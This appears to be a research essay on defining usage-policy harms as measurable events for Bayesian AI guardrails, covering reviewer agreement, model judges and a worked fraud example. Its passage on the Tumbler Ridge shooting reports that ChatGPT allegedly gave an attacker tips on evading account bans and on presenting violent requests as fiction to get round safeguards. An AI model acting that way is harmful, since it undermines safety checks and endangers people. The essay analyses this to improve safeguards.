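A campaign may use ChatGPT to summarise polls, plan events, brainstorm slogans or draft a speech that a person will deliver. It may not use ChatGPT to create or automatically distribute campaign emails, texts and posts, to choose which voters get which message, or to run a public chatbot. Having a person check tailored messages before sending them doesn't make them acceptable, although human review is a defence under the rule on high-stakes actions.

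An observer can apply much of this without judging whether a message is fair or anyone's motives are good. For example, the event could be a user sending, during March 2027, at least 500 AI-written messages that name a candidate and ask people to vote for or against that person. The designer has to choose the threshold of 500, because OpenAI doesn't specify how many messages count as "scaled". A large audience isn't enough to make a use "scaled", since a candidate may read one AI-drafted speech to 5,000 people. Deciding what counts as "implied" advocacy, which OpenAI also includes, still takes judgement. A message praising a mayor's new bridge a week before an election might be advocacy or local news.

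OpenAI made the term clearer partly by leaving out whether the messages deceive or harm anyone. Its stated reason is to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI. Anthropic instead bans deception in politics, which is closer to most people's idea of harm but harder to define as an event than what OpenAI bans. Anthropic's rule would seem to allow 40,000 honest campaign emails, as long as they don't hide that a machine wrote them.

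### Cruelty to AI models

Anthropic forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models", and people disagree about whether this clause protects anybody. A reviewer can see the behaviour in transcripts and count the abusive messages. Deciding whether the abuse was needless takes judgement, though a researcher testing how Claude responds to insults presumably has a good reason for it.

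If H is the event that the model suffers, no one can tell from the records whether H occurred, because there is no agreed test for whether an AI model can suffer. A designer could instead define H as 50 abusive messages within an hour, but that would identify breaches of the clause without showing that anyone was harmed.

Anthropic doesn't explain in the clause why it prohibits the behaviour, and its reason could be one that doesn't depend on suffering. Kant argued that people who are cruel to animals become harder towards other people, and the same might be true of people who are cruel to chatbots. Researchers could study that effect by comparing how users treat other people before and after being cruel to a chatbot, though the change from a single conversation would probably be too small to detect.

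### When benefits outweigh harms

Google may make exceptions to its policy "where harms are outweighed by substantial benefits to the public". To apply this exception, someone has to decide how much public benefit is enough to outweigh a given harm.

For example, a reporter might want a Google model to search leaked patient records for deaths that a hospital has concealed. The search would reveal the illnesses of 300 patients to the reporter, and the resulting article would prevent ten deaths the following year. Google doesn't specify how many privacy violations one prevented death outweighs. If the number is 100, the benefit outweighs up to 1,000 violations and the exception applies, but if it is only 20, the limit is 200 and the exception doesn't apply.

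A predictor can estimate both harm and benefit, but a threshold on the probability of H uses only the harm estimate. The designer would need a rule that subtracts harms from benefits, and would have to choose how much benefit offsets a given amount of harm.

### Giving each reading a probability

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) offers a partial answer to the problem of vague rules. The paper explains that ordinary training can leave a system relying on one explanation of the data when another fits equally well. A Bayesian predictor instead averages its estimates over all the plausible explanations, weighted by how likely each is, and it can treat readings of a safety rule in the same way. A guardrail can then reject an action that is dangerous under only some of the readings.

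With the gym's emails, for example, the predictor might consider three readings of "manipulative", each of which yields a different event. The weights and probabilities in the table are invented.

| Reading | Event over the next six months | Weight of the reading | Probability of the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | At least 5% of recipients stay because they believe something false | 50% | 1% |
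| Pressure | At least 5% stay mainly out of guilt | 30% | 10% |
| Regret | At least 5% stay and later wish they had left | 20% | 40% |

The average is:

0.50 × 0.01 + 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.115, or 11.5%

The most cautious reading gives 40%. With an absolute threshold of 20%, a guardrail that averages would release the emails, and one that uses the most cautious reading would withhold them.

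The cautious method needs a cutoff because almost any request is harmful under some far-fetched reading. Bengio and colleagues (2024) rank theories from most to least likely and keep a theory if its weight is at least a set fraction of the combined weight of that theory and all the likelier ones. The regret reading's weight is 0.2/1.0 = 20% of that combined weight, and the pressure reading's is 0.3/0.8 = 37.5%. A 10% cutoff keeps all three readings, so the cautious estimate is 40%. A 30% cutoff drops the regret reading, and the cautious estimate falls to 10%. That is lower than the average of 11.5%, so the cautious method can be less cautious than averaging.

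Similarly, in the exploding game experiment, the cautious method with a strict cutoff usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a true 50% chance of causing an explosion. Averaging caused no explosions when the allowed risk was small, but many when it was larger.

### Where evidence helps and where somebody has to choose

New evidence can change the weights. Suppose Anthropic published a help article that gave, as an example of manipulation, truthful emails that wear customers down until they keep a subscription they don't want. Suppose also that Anthropic would choose this example with a probability of 10% if by "manipulation" it means deception, 60% if it means pressure and 80% if it means regret. By Bayes' rule, the weights become about 13%, 46% and 41%, and the average rises from 11.5% to 21%. A guardrail that averages would now withhold the emails. OpenAI's article on campaigning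 is real evidence of this kind, because it makes some readings of the policy much less likely.

This works if the developer had a particular meaning in mind. Bengio and colleagues (2026) require that the predictor not confidently rule out the intended reading unless the data prove it wrong. They suggest testing a predictor's understanding by checking whether its estimates stay the same across paraphrases and translations of a statement.

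Anthropic may never have decided whether truthful emails that cause regret are manipulative. If all three readings fit every published example equally well, no amount of data will change the predictor's initial weights, and the result will depend on how the designer set them.

The case for caution also assumes that one of the candidates is correct. The 2024 paper compares the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the right theory, so the true risk can't be higher than the most worried member's estimate. When people disagree about values, there may be no observation that could prove any member right. Averaging then works like a weighted vote, while under the cautious method a single reading above the cutoff is enough to block an action. If one reading of "hateful" includes blasphemy, the cautious method could block satire of any religion, while averaging might allow most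 of it. Choosing between the two methods is a political decision about whose objections count, which better forecasts won't settle. Bengio and colleagues (2026) say that people should make the normative choice of H.

The same is true of cruelty to models. If a predictor gives a 2% probability to the view that Claude can suffer, the average estimate of suffering can't exceed 2%, so it would never reach a 20% threshold. The cautious method would count the possible suffering if its cutoff were low enough to keep that view. A designer has to decide whether a small chance of great suffering justifies restricting what users do.

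In the case of the leaked hospital records, it isn't clear which reading is the cautious one. If the two exchange rates are equally likely, the average is 60 privacy violations per death prevented. Preventing ten deaths is then worth 600 violations, so the reporter gets help. Using the lower rate of 20 would protect the 300 patients' privacy, but it would be reckless towards the ten people who would die the following year.

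## How consistently people and machines apply the clauses

When a clause depends on a contested word such as "manipulative", a designer could define H as reviewers' verdict. This works only if reviewers usually agree on a case.

### From clauses to test prompts

The first large test built from usage policies dates from 2024. In *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), a group that included Klyman read 16 policies from nine AI developers and eight government documents from the EU, the United States and China line by line, and sorted similar passages by hand into 314 risk categories. They avoided using language models for this in case a model made something up.

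The sorting removed many of the conditions in the original clauses. OpenAI's policy at the time forbade tailored legal, medical or financial advice "without review by a qualified professional". Google's policy for its open-weight Gemma models forbade practising a profession without a licence and making misleading claims of expertise. The group put these rules under the same risk, advice in heavily regulated industries. That label doesn't show whether the problem is a missing review, a missing licence or deception.

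*AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) then used 5,694 prompts to test whether models refuse requests in these categories. AI models drafted the prompts, and people edited them to make the risky intention clear. GPT-4o scored each answer 1 if it refused the request, 0.5 if it was ambiguous, and 0 if it helped, even with a warning.

One prompt tells the model that it is an assistant at a bank and asks whether a client with a credit score of 720 should get a $50,000 loan. A model scores 0 if it simply makes the decision. Anthropic's current policy, however, allows the bank to use such a recommendation if a qualified person reviews it and the client knows that AI was involved. The prompt mentions neither condition, so the exchange doesn't show whether the bank is breaking the rule. The Claude 3 models refused fewer than 20% of the prompts about advice in regulated industries. Zeng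 and colleagues treat this low refusal rate as a safety gap, although they acknowledge that real products may include human checks.

Refusals are also weak evidence of what a policy forbids. The two newest versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo in the test refused fewer than 10% of the prompts about military uses. Zeng and colleagues connect this with OpenAI's removal of "military and warfare" from its policy in January 2024, but one of those versions came out in November 2023, before the removal. The average refusal rate across all the categories in OpenAI's policies also fell, from above 60% in older versions of the model to below 40% in the newest, so the military figure may just be part of a general decline.

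Five of the researchers scored 1,716 answers themselves to check GPT-4o's scores. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 if two judges always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance, was 0.86. GPT-4o therefore recognised refusals about as well as the researchers did. This doesn't show that two reviewers would agree on whether a user had violated a clause.

### How often people agree

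More recent studies measure agreement on written rules directly, although the rules are not AI developers' usage policies. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people judged AI models' answers, each against one named violation. In *TenetBench* (2026), three people applied norms from Russian codes of professional ethics. Poudyal (*Mapping the Authorized Boundary*, 2026) applied 20 Australian universities' rules on AI to 15 invented cases of student conduct, and a second person independently judged a quarter of the combinations. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) covers posts on Twitter. The raters in *Paved with True Intents* judged prompts that were hard for a classifier to sort.

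| Study | What people had to decide | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Whether an answer commits one named violation | 88.9% of 90 items; kappa 0.76 |
| *TenetBench* | Whether a professional norm has been violated | All three people agree on 75% of items |
| *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* | Whether a post is adult content | Kappa 0.71 |
| The same | Whether a post is hateful, offensive or neutral | Kappa 0.50 |
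| The same | Whether a post is a scam | Kappa 0.25 |
| *Paved with True Intents* | Whether a difficult prompt is harmful | Kappa 0.55 |
| Poudyal | Which of five verdicts a university's rules support | 57.3% of 75 cases; kappa 0.395 |

The figures are not strictly comparable, because the studies use different samples and different versions of kappa. Still, people agree most when they answer one narrow question about something they can see. Nudity is visible in a post, but whether an investment offer is a scam depends on whether the seller's promises are false, which a reader usually can't check.

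Poudyal's raters had a harder task because they had to find the relevant rule among several documents and choose from five options, which included both "potential policy breach" and "indeterminate". Explicit wording made a clear difference in the main results. When the assignment itself banned AI, Poudyal reached the same verdict for all 20 universities. The verdicts varied most when a student openly used AI to rewrite sentences or draft a paragraph, because disclosing AI use doesn't necessarily make it allowed.

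A high percentage of agreement can be misleading when violations are rare. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), two people checked 30 runs of AI agents for policy violations and agreed on 27. A panel of three AI models then matched the human verdict on 24 runs, or 80%. The panel found only one of the five violations in the human verdict, and it would have matched on 25 runs if it had never reported a violation.

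Kappa corrects for this. The panel flagged three runs in total, so by chance alone it would have matched the human verdict on (5/30 × 3/30) + (25/30 × 27/30) = 76.7% of runs. Kappa is the share of the remaining agreement that the panel achieved:

(0.800 − 0.767) / (1 − 0.767) ≈ 0.14

Violations are probably also rare in ordinary chatbot use, so a developer that reports only percentage agreement may be hiding the same problem.

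### How often models agree

Human review of every answer would be too slow, so most of the judges would be models. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, gave Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the full text of OpenAI's Model Spec, its rules for how its models should behave. Each judged whether 5,000 answers from OpenAI's models complied. Pairs of judges agreed on between 67.5% and 76.8% of the answers, and kappa for all three was 0.42. Claude found a problem with 48.1% of the answers, compared with about 36% for each of the others. The prompts deliberately set two values against each other, so agreement would probably be higher on everyday questions.

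The wording of some rules led models to different judgments. When a parent asked for a science curriculum without evolution or climate change, o3 accepted the answer because nothing in it was false, while Claude judged that leaving out established theories broke the rule on factual accuracy. In another case, o3 judged that an explanation of how banks assess loans needed a disclaimer, but Claude classed it as an educational example that needed none. In a third, a model refused to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of the Holocaust in slang and emojis. Gemini accepted the refusal under a rule that lets models push back against requests that harm the user's interests, but Claude rejected it because another rule allows users to have their own material transformed.

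*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution, another set of rules for model behaviour. Five open-weight models applied each rule to 1,000 real conversations. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the rest in more than half of the conversations. Requiring unanimity is a strict test, because five models that each independently departed from the usual verdict only 13% of the time would still disagree in about half of all cases.

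The models agreed much less on some rules. In more than 85% of conversations, they failed to agree on whether an answer followed the rule that it should "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit". Most conversations are about something else, such as a recipe or an email, and the rule doesn't specify whether an answer complies if the subject never comes up. Usage policies have a similar problem when they require users to do something, such as Meta's requirement that they disclose the known dangers of an AI system.

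He and colleagues reduced the disagreement by telling all the models to interpret the rules the same way, for example narrowly or broadly. They tried 12 such instructions, based on how judges read statutes, on the five most disputed rules. Most instructions helped with some rules, but only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit. A designer could similarly specify whether an exception at the end of a usage policy section overrides the items above it.

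Newer models agree more, at least when they have a good record of the facts. In *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon judged 200 decisions from simulations. The majority verdict matched the simulation's label in all the cases labelled as violations and 98% of the benign ones, but in only 85% of the cases the researchers chose for being uncertain. Agreement between pairs of models, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.62 to 0.77. The labels came from recorded actions and facts about the simulated world, which a developer doesn't have when reading a stranger's conversation with a model.

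Models can also agree with one another and be wrong. In *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (2026), three models classified passages from privacy policies, and their agreement with one another had a kappa of 0.858. When three law students had all given a passage the same label, the models' result matched it 81.3% of the time. The match rate fell to 57.7% on passages where the students disagreed. Models from different companies probably learn from much of the same text, so their classifications are less independent than they seem.

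### Why judges disagree

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) separates three causes of disagreement among annotators: mistakes about the task, ambiguous rules and differences in values. It studies 350 conversations with AI models, each rated for safety by 123 people.

Some raters marked a conversation as unsafe because the user had written something harmful, although their task was to judge only the model's reply. Better training would fix this. Others objected when a model changed the subject instead of refusing, and the instructions didn't make clear whether that was good enough. A developer could settle that by adding a sentence to the instructions. But raters with a college education were more likely than others to object when a model suggested tea for a cough, perhaps because they saw it as medical advice. Clearer wording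 could get everyone to apply the same rule, but someone would first have to decide whose view the rule should follow.

Judges may also lack information. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), a person and an automated judge disagreed about 33 answers, mostly over whether the model had given "safe help" or simply done what the user asked. Their instructions covered only the model's output, and without the original request the judges sometimes could not tell whether the model had held anything back.

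Even a modest error rate would cause serious problems if H were defined as one reviewer's verdict. Suppose reviewers misjudge 6% of cases at random, which would produce about the level of agreement in *EUDAIMONIA*. If 1% of answers really violate a clause, reviewers correctly flag 0.94% of all answers and wrongly flag 5.94%, so about 86% of the flags are mistakes. Real errors are concentrated in borderline cases, so reviewers would do better than this on clearly harmless answers, but a reliable definition of harm matters most for a guardrail in the borderline cases.

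A larger panel would remove much of the random error but not the errors that all its members share, and the designer would still have to choose between different values.

### What developers look for and count

Developers mostly judge whether someone has broken a clause by what that person asks the model for. Google gives five examples of the misuse that its automated systems and human reviewers look for. Three begin with "attempting to generate", so a request can count as misuse even if the model produces nothing. Only the example about fraud and scams involves using the content afterwards.

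Other companies build products through Google's Gemini API. Google's *Abuse monitoring* explains that the company keeps the API's prompts, context and outputs for 55 days to detect violations. Staff may read flagged material and confirm or correct the automated classification. This works for judging a conversation but would be a poor way to test predictions of harm, because Google would have deleted the conversation by the time a harm appeared three months later. Google also promises not to use these logs to train AI models.

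Anthropic says that a block does not by itself indicate a violation, so blocked outputs can't be used to count violations. A ban doesn't prove a violation either, because Anthropic can act on suspicion.

Anthropic reports banning 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025, archived report) and 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025, Transparency Hub). No AI Lockout, a campaign against account bans, quotes Anthropic's figure for the second half of 2025 as 1.45 million. These figures don't measure harm, because one spammer may have thousands of accounts, and a ban for planning an attack counts the same as a ban for opening a second account after losing the first.

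Appeal figures are a poor measure of how often users are wrongly banned. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, equal to about 3.3% of the appeals. But there were only about 36 appeals for every 1,000 bans, and the data don't include wrongly banned users who didn't appeal.

Known child sexual abuse material is easier to judge consistently. Anthropic compares uploaded files with a list of digital fingerprints of such material, a method known as hash-matching. The software always gives the same result for the same file and list. New material has no fingerprint on the list, so Anthropic also uses classifiers, which can make mistakes.

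OpenAI's threat reports describe selected cases in more detail. By October 2025, OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks that violated its policies (OpenAI, 2025). In one case, it banned accounts that "were attempting to use the model" to develop malware, so an attempt was enough for a ban (OpenAI, 2025). Investigators linked the accounts to Russian-speaking criminals partly through posts in a Telegram channel. Similarly, OpenAI's investigation of scammers in Cambodia began with a lead from WhatsApp (OpenAI, *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation*, 2026). A predictor with only a few seconds to judge one answer would often lack this kind of evidence.

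Some cases include events outside the conversation. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) shows an AI-edited picture that a probably fake account posted on X. An observer can confirm from the post alone that the picture was published, but not whether it deceived anyone.

A relative threshold might have allowed much of the activity in these reports. In October 2025, OpenAI wrote that attackers were using AI to speed up familiar methods and were not gaining new offensive abilities. A scammer who uses AI to save ten minutes on a message that would have gone out anyway still violates the policy, even though the probability of a loss hardly changes.

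### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

A justified ban can also fail to prevent harm. In February 2026, an 18-year-old carried out a mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School in British Columbia. According to MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026), ChatGPT reportedly gave the attacker tips on avoiding "another account ban", which implies that OpenAI had banned at least one account before.

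British Columbia is suing OpenAI in California. The province alleges that the company flagged conversations linked to the Tumbler Ridge shooting but failed to warn the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

In September, the magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had vividly described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom, according to the Winnipeg Free Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026). ChatGPT had also reportedly advised the attacker to present violent scenarios as fiction to get around its safeguards. The magazine did not describe its sources. Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, reported that the journalist was still seeking answers from the company.

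If the province is right, OpenAI recognised that something was wrong with the conversations. But deciding that a user has broken a rule on violence doesn't settle whether to call the police, which requires a forecast of what the user will do and a higher threshold than refusing to answer. Suppose a user's predicted chance of attacking somebody within a year is 0.5%. That is easily enough to justify refusing to describe a shooting in a classroom. But if the company reported everybody at that level, the police would investigate about 199 people who would not attack anyone for each person who would.

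The shooting alone is not enough to judge whether a forecast of 0.5% would have been too low, since that forecast implies one attack among 200 such users. A company also needs separate thresholds for H when deciding whether to refuse an answer, close an account or call the police, because a wrong forecast has different consequences in each case.

Closing an account may also do little to reduce the risk. It cuts off the model's help only until the user opens another account or switches models, and it doesn't remove a weapon or change anyone's plans.

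The reported advice about fiction would make less difference to a checker that predicts harm well than to one that makes an exception for stories. Calling a scene fictional normally lowers the estimated chance of an attack, but not if the user first asked for the information directly and then asked how to present it as fiction. Like the fraudster's question about hiding a changed account number, that request is evidence of what the user plans to do.

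## Sorting one whole policy and building a combined definition

Google's usage policy has only 20 items, few enough to sort one by one according to what a designer would need in order to apply each of them. The sorting below uses five classes:

- **Outcome:** the item concerns an injury, a financial loss or a disruption that records could later confirm.
- **Output:** part of what the item forbids is a kind of text, image or code that a checker can recognise in the answer.
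- **Record:** the item depends partly on a fact such as consent, disclosure or human supervision, which a log or document could show.
- **Purpose:** the item states the user's purpose, or names something the user can't do without one, such as fraud.
- **Judgement:** somebody has to interpret the law, or a word that people apply differently to the same facts.

An item can belong to several classes because each class may cover a different part of it. The sorting uses the main wording of Google's items and leaves out the examples after a dash, which illustrate a rule but don't limit it.

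| Item | Classes | Where a reader could differ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Child sexual abuse or exploitation | Output | Add judgement: a news report also "relates to" abuse |
| 1.2 Violent extremism or terrorism | Outcome, judgement | Add purpose: an attacker's aims are part of what makes an attack terrorism |
| 1.3 Non-consensual intimate imagery | Output, record | |
| 1.4 Self-harm | Outcome | Add purpose: self-harm is deliberate |
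| 1.5 Illegal activities | Judgement | Add output: one example is instructions for making illegal substances |
| 1.6 Violating the rights of others | Judgement | Add record: the example is a lack of consent |
| 1.7 Tracking people without consent | Record | |
| 1.8 Automated decisions without human supervision | Record, judgement | |
| 2.1 Spam, phishing or malware | Output | Add outcome: malware damages computers. Add purpose: phishing is deliberate |
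| 2.2 Disrupting infrastructure or services | Outcome | |
| 2.3 Getting round safety filters | Output | |
| 3.1 Hatred or hate speech | Output, judgement | |
| 3.2 Harassment, bullying or insults | Output, judgement | |
| 3.3 Violence or incitement | Outcome, output | |
| 3.4 Sexually explicit content | Output | Add purpose: the example is content made for sexual gratification |
| 4.1 Frauds and scams | Outcome, purpose | Remove outcome: fraud can happen without a loss |
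| 4.2 Undisclosed impersonation | Record, purpose | Add output: a checker can often see that a message is in someone else's name |
| 4.3 Misleading claims of expertise | Record, purpose, judgement | |
| 4.4 Misleading claims about government or health | Purpose, judgement | |
| 4.5 Passing off AI content as human | Record, purpose | |

The counts are:

| Class | Items | Range if a reader differs |
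|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 5 | 4 to 6 |
| Output | 8 | 8 to 10 |
| Record | 6 | 6 to 7 |
| Purpose | 5 | 5 to 9 |
| Judgement | 8 | 8 to 9 |

Two of the 20 items, those on self-harm and on disrupting services, require only an outcome event. If self-harm also depends on purpose, that leaves only the item on disrupting services. Eleven items involve purpose or judgement, or 15 if a reader adds every disputed class.

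The sorting would change most if it included the general exceptions in the policy's last sentence, such as the one for public benefit. All 20 items would then require judgement.

### The matching clauses in the other three policies

The comparison between Google's policy and the others uses the whole group of items in each policy that contains the ban on fraud. In Google's policy, this group is the fourth heading, on misinformation and misrepresentation. In OpenAI's, it is the list under "Empower people"; in Anthropic's, the section on fraudulent, abusive or predatory practices; and in Meta's Llama 4 policy, the heading on intentional deception.

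| Developer | Items | Approximate words | Items with an outcome | Items with neither purpose nor judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 | 80 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 4 | 80 | 1 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 160 | 3 | 3 |
| Meta | 6 | 70 | 1 | 0 |

Anthropic's group is twice as long as Google's and has three items with an outcome, while Google's has one. The three cover fraudulent schemes, fraudulent products and exploitative practices such as pyramid schemes. A designer could use the same event, somebody losing money, for all of them, so the longer text adds little that an outcome event could capture.

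Anthropic's policy adds conditions that could be verified from a record or by a checker. For example, it forbids users to submit AI-assisted work "without proper permission or attribution", while OpenAI's equivalent item is just "academic dishonesty". Anthropic's other two items that depend on neither purpose nor judgement cover spam and forged documents.

Meta's count is zero only if the heading, which mentions intention, applies to every item below it. Otherwise, three of the six items have no purpose element: spam, impersonation without consent, and presenting the model's output as human work.

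The fraud clauses follow the same pattern. OpenAI's has six words, and Anthropic's has 24, most of which name methods such as phishing and extortion. OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT agent use a longer wording that forbids "deceiving others for financial gain or manipulation", which adds a purpose but not a result.

### Fraud in four parts

Fraud is a good test for a combined definition because an outcome event alone covers it badly. Under section 2 of the United Kingdom's *Fraud Act 2006*, a person who dishonestly makes a false representation, intending to make a gain, cause a loss or expose somebody to a risk of loss, commits fraud even if nobody loses anything.

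The US federal wire fraud law doesn't require a loss either. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Kousisis v. United States and the Reach of Federal Fraud Statutes* (2025), the Supreme Court held that it covers schemes that neither cause nor aim at economic loss. If someone sells museum tickets to parents at the normal price by falsely saying that the profits go to their children's school, the parents get what they paid for, but the sale may still be fraud.

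Suppose a user asks a model for a text message to 200 parents. The message is to come from a primary school, ask for $30 for a museum trip and include a payment link. A combined definition could put four questions to this request:

| Part | Question |
|---|---|
| Output check | Does the answer ask anybody for money? |
| Recorded permission | Has the school approved this user and this payment link? |
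| Outcome | How likely is it that, within 30 days, a parent pays for a trip the school isn't running and gets no refund in the following 60 days? |
| Purpose | How likely is it that the user wants to deceive the parents? |

The definition also needs a rule for combining its parts. In this version, the system releases any answer that doesn't ask for money. It withholds an answer that asks for money if the probability of a loss is at least 1% or the probability of a deceptive purpose is at least 10%. The permission record has no threshold of its own, but it changes both probabilities.

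With invented numbers, 2% of people who make this request are fraudsters, and a fraudster has a 40% chance of getting at least one payment. Honest staff have a 0.05% chance of causing such a loss by mistake, for instance by announcing a trip that the school has already cancelled. Before the system looks for a record, the probability of a loss is:

0.02 × 0.40 + 0.98 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.0085, or 0.85%

The message does ask for money, but both estimates are below their thresholds, so the system would release it. The system then asks for the school's approval. Suppose 90% of honest staff can supply it and no fraudster can. If the user can't, the probability of a deceptive purpose becomes:

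0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.10) ≈ 0.17, or 17%

The probability of a loss rises to about 6.8%. Both estimates now exceed their thresholds, so the system withholds the message. If the user had supplied the approval, the probability of a loss would have fallen to 0.05% and the system would have released the message. Among 1,000 people with this request, the rule stops all 20 fraudsters, eight of whom would have succeeded, but also refuses 98 honest staff who have no approval to show.

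For other requests, different parts of the definition decide the outcome. If the user asks only for the museum's ticket prices, the output check releases the answer, even if the user is planning a fraud. If the user admits that there is no trip, but the school has already warned parents about fake messages, the chance of a loss may be only 0.3%, but the system still withholds the message because of the purpose estimate.

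The outcome part can also block an honest user, such as an approved secretary who reuses last year's message and creates a 5% risk that parents pay for a trip that isn't happening. A designer could avoid this by blocking only requests that have both a likely loss and a likely deceptive purpose, but the system would then help a fraudster whose plan will probably fail.

### More parts, more errors

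If each of the four parts gives the right result 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, all four are right only 81% of the time. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a similar test, in which models received several policies at once and a result counted as correct only if the model classified the text correctly under every policy. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model, which OpenAI built to apply written policies, was correct on 46.3% of the test items, GPT-5 Thinking on 43.2%, and an internal OpenAI tool on 52.2%.

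Four independent labels that were each right 82.5% of the time would also all be right in 46.3% of cases, so the combined score can be low even when performance on each policy is fairly good. Newer models probably do better, but their errors combine in the same way.

Some errors do not change the decision. Without the school's approval, the system withholds the message because of the likely loss, even if it badly underestimates the chance of a deceptive purpose. But because either estimate can block an answer, either can also lead the system to refuse an honest user.

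*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., 2024) partly answers the worry about combining errors. It proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm stays at or below a limit at every point in time. To find the limit, the guardrail multiplies each theory's current weight by the probability of harm under that theory, takes the largest result, and divides it by δ times the starting weight of the correct theory. The true probability can exceed the limit only if misleading data push the correct theory's weight below δ times its starting value. This condition doesn't depend on which event H is, so one value of δ can cover both the loss and the purpose if the same theories supply both estimates. The guarantee doesn't cover the output check or the permission record.

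The limit can be very cautious. If δ is 5% and the correct theory started with a weight of 1%, the divisor is 0.0005. A theory that now has a weight of only 0.1% and gives a 1% probability of harm then raises the limit to at least 2%. More data may never help with purpose, because theories that differ only in what users want can fit all the records equally well.

### Auditing the purpose estimate

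An auditor can't tell from loss records whether the predictor is right about a user's purpose, but with enough computing power could test whether its estimate follows from its data and starting assumptions. This is possible because a statement such as "the data imply a less than 10% chance that this user wants to deceive the parents" is either true or false, even though nobody can observe the purpose itself. Bengio and colleagues (2026) suggest leaving a margin for the predictor's own error. If the limit is 10% and the estimates may be off by two percentage points, the system should release an answer only when the estimated chance of a deceptive purpose is below 8%.

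This would not tell the auditor whether a particular user was honest. A recorded fact that can replace part of the purpose estimate also gives users something they can correct. If the system refuses a secretary because of a 17% estimate, the secretary cannot disprove the estimate but can ask the head teacher for a letter of approval.

### When the policy changes

Developers revise their policies often. OpenAI's changelog lists 14 dated changes between February 2021 and October 2026, or about one every five months. A developer may also change a policy's wording while regarding the rule as the same. When Anthropic revised its rules on law enforcement in 2025, it said the update did not change what it allowed or prohibited.

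Google's 2024 revision shows why this matters for a predictor. The March 2023 version forbade "making automated decisions" in areas such as employment and housing, without mentioning human supervision. The current text forbids such decisions only if nobody supervises them and they materially harm someone's rights. A landlord whose staff supervise a model that rejects tenants therefore violates the old wording but not the current wording. Google nevertheless said the revision introduced no new policies. The revision also dropped an item on content that "may have unfair or adverse impacts on people".

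A predictor's target needs to be more stable than this. In the safety argument of Bengio and colleagues (2026), the designer fixes H first, and the limit on dangerous predictors applies only to that event and its risk threshold. They say the choice of H affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis, which suggests a designer could change H without retraining. But they also require training to give a minimum weight to the guardrail's questions about H, and a new H could lead to questions that received almost no weight.

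Changing H also makes past tests less useful. If a predictor has forecast thousands of losses of at least $500, its record doesn't establish how well it forecasts losses of $30.

A designer could refer to one dated version of the policy. ConductAtlas stores a copy of the Anthropic policy that took effect on 12 November 2026, with a digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change to the text. The definition would then stay fixed, but the guardrail would keep enforcing that version after Anthropic replaced it.

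### A short list beside a broad policy

The alternative is to separate the two tasks. A predictor would cover a short list of severe outcomes that stays the same for years, such as an attack that kills at least 100 people or thefts of at least $10 million from one bank's customers within a month. Other systems would apply the full usage policy, which the developer could revise at any time.

The technology for the second task already exists. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes models that read a policy together with the text they classify. A developer can therefore change the policy without retraining the model, whereas a traditional classifier is trained on labelled examples and is never given the policy. OpenAI often launches a model with stricter policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks.

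This flexibility has drawbacks. For some launches, safety reasoning used up to 16% of OpenAI's total computing power. To save time, the company uses small, fast classifiers to pick out content that needs a closer look. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform the models that read a policy.

Mistakes in applying the policy are often easier to reverse than severe harms. When Google confirms a violation, it notifies the user, and repeated violations may lead to account restrictions, which the user can appeal. Deaths from an attack that kills 100 people can't be reversed, so it makes sense to forecast such attacks and use ordinary enforcement for most of the policy.

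Keeping the list short also limits false alarms. If the test for each event wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless answers, ten tests together block at most 1% of them, but 200 could block up to 20%.

The main objection is that most victims of misuse suffer harms too small for the list. An event defined as losses of at least $10 million does not protect a pensioner who loses $50,000 to a scam. The designer could lower the limit or add an event for individual losses, but the same reasoning would justify adding many other events, and the list would soon be as long as a usage policy. Many small frauds could also add up to a severe event even if no single answer raises its probability much, and the predictor could miss this unless it considers the answers together.

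For fraud, the two-layer design still seems better than putting all four parts into H. If all 200 parents paid for the museum trip, they would lose $6,000, so the predictor would almost certainly release the message. The systems that apply the policy could then require the school's approval, and the developer could revise that requirement the following week without changing H.
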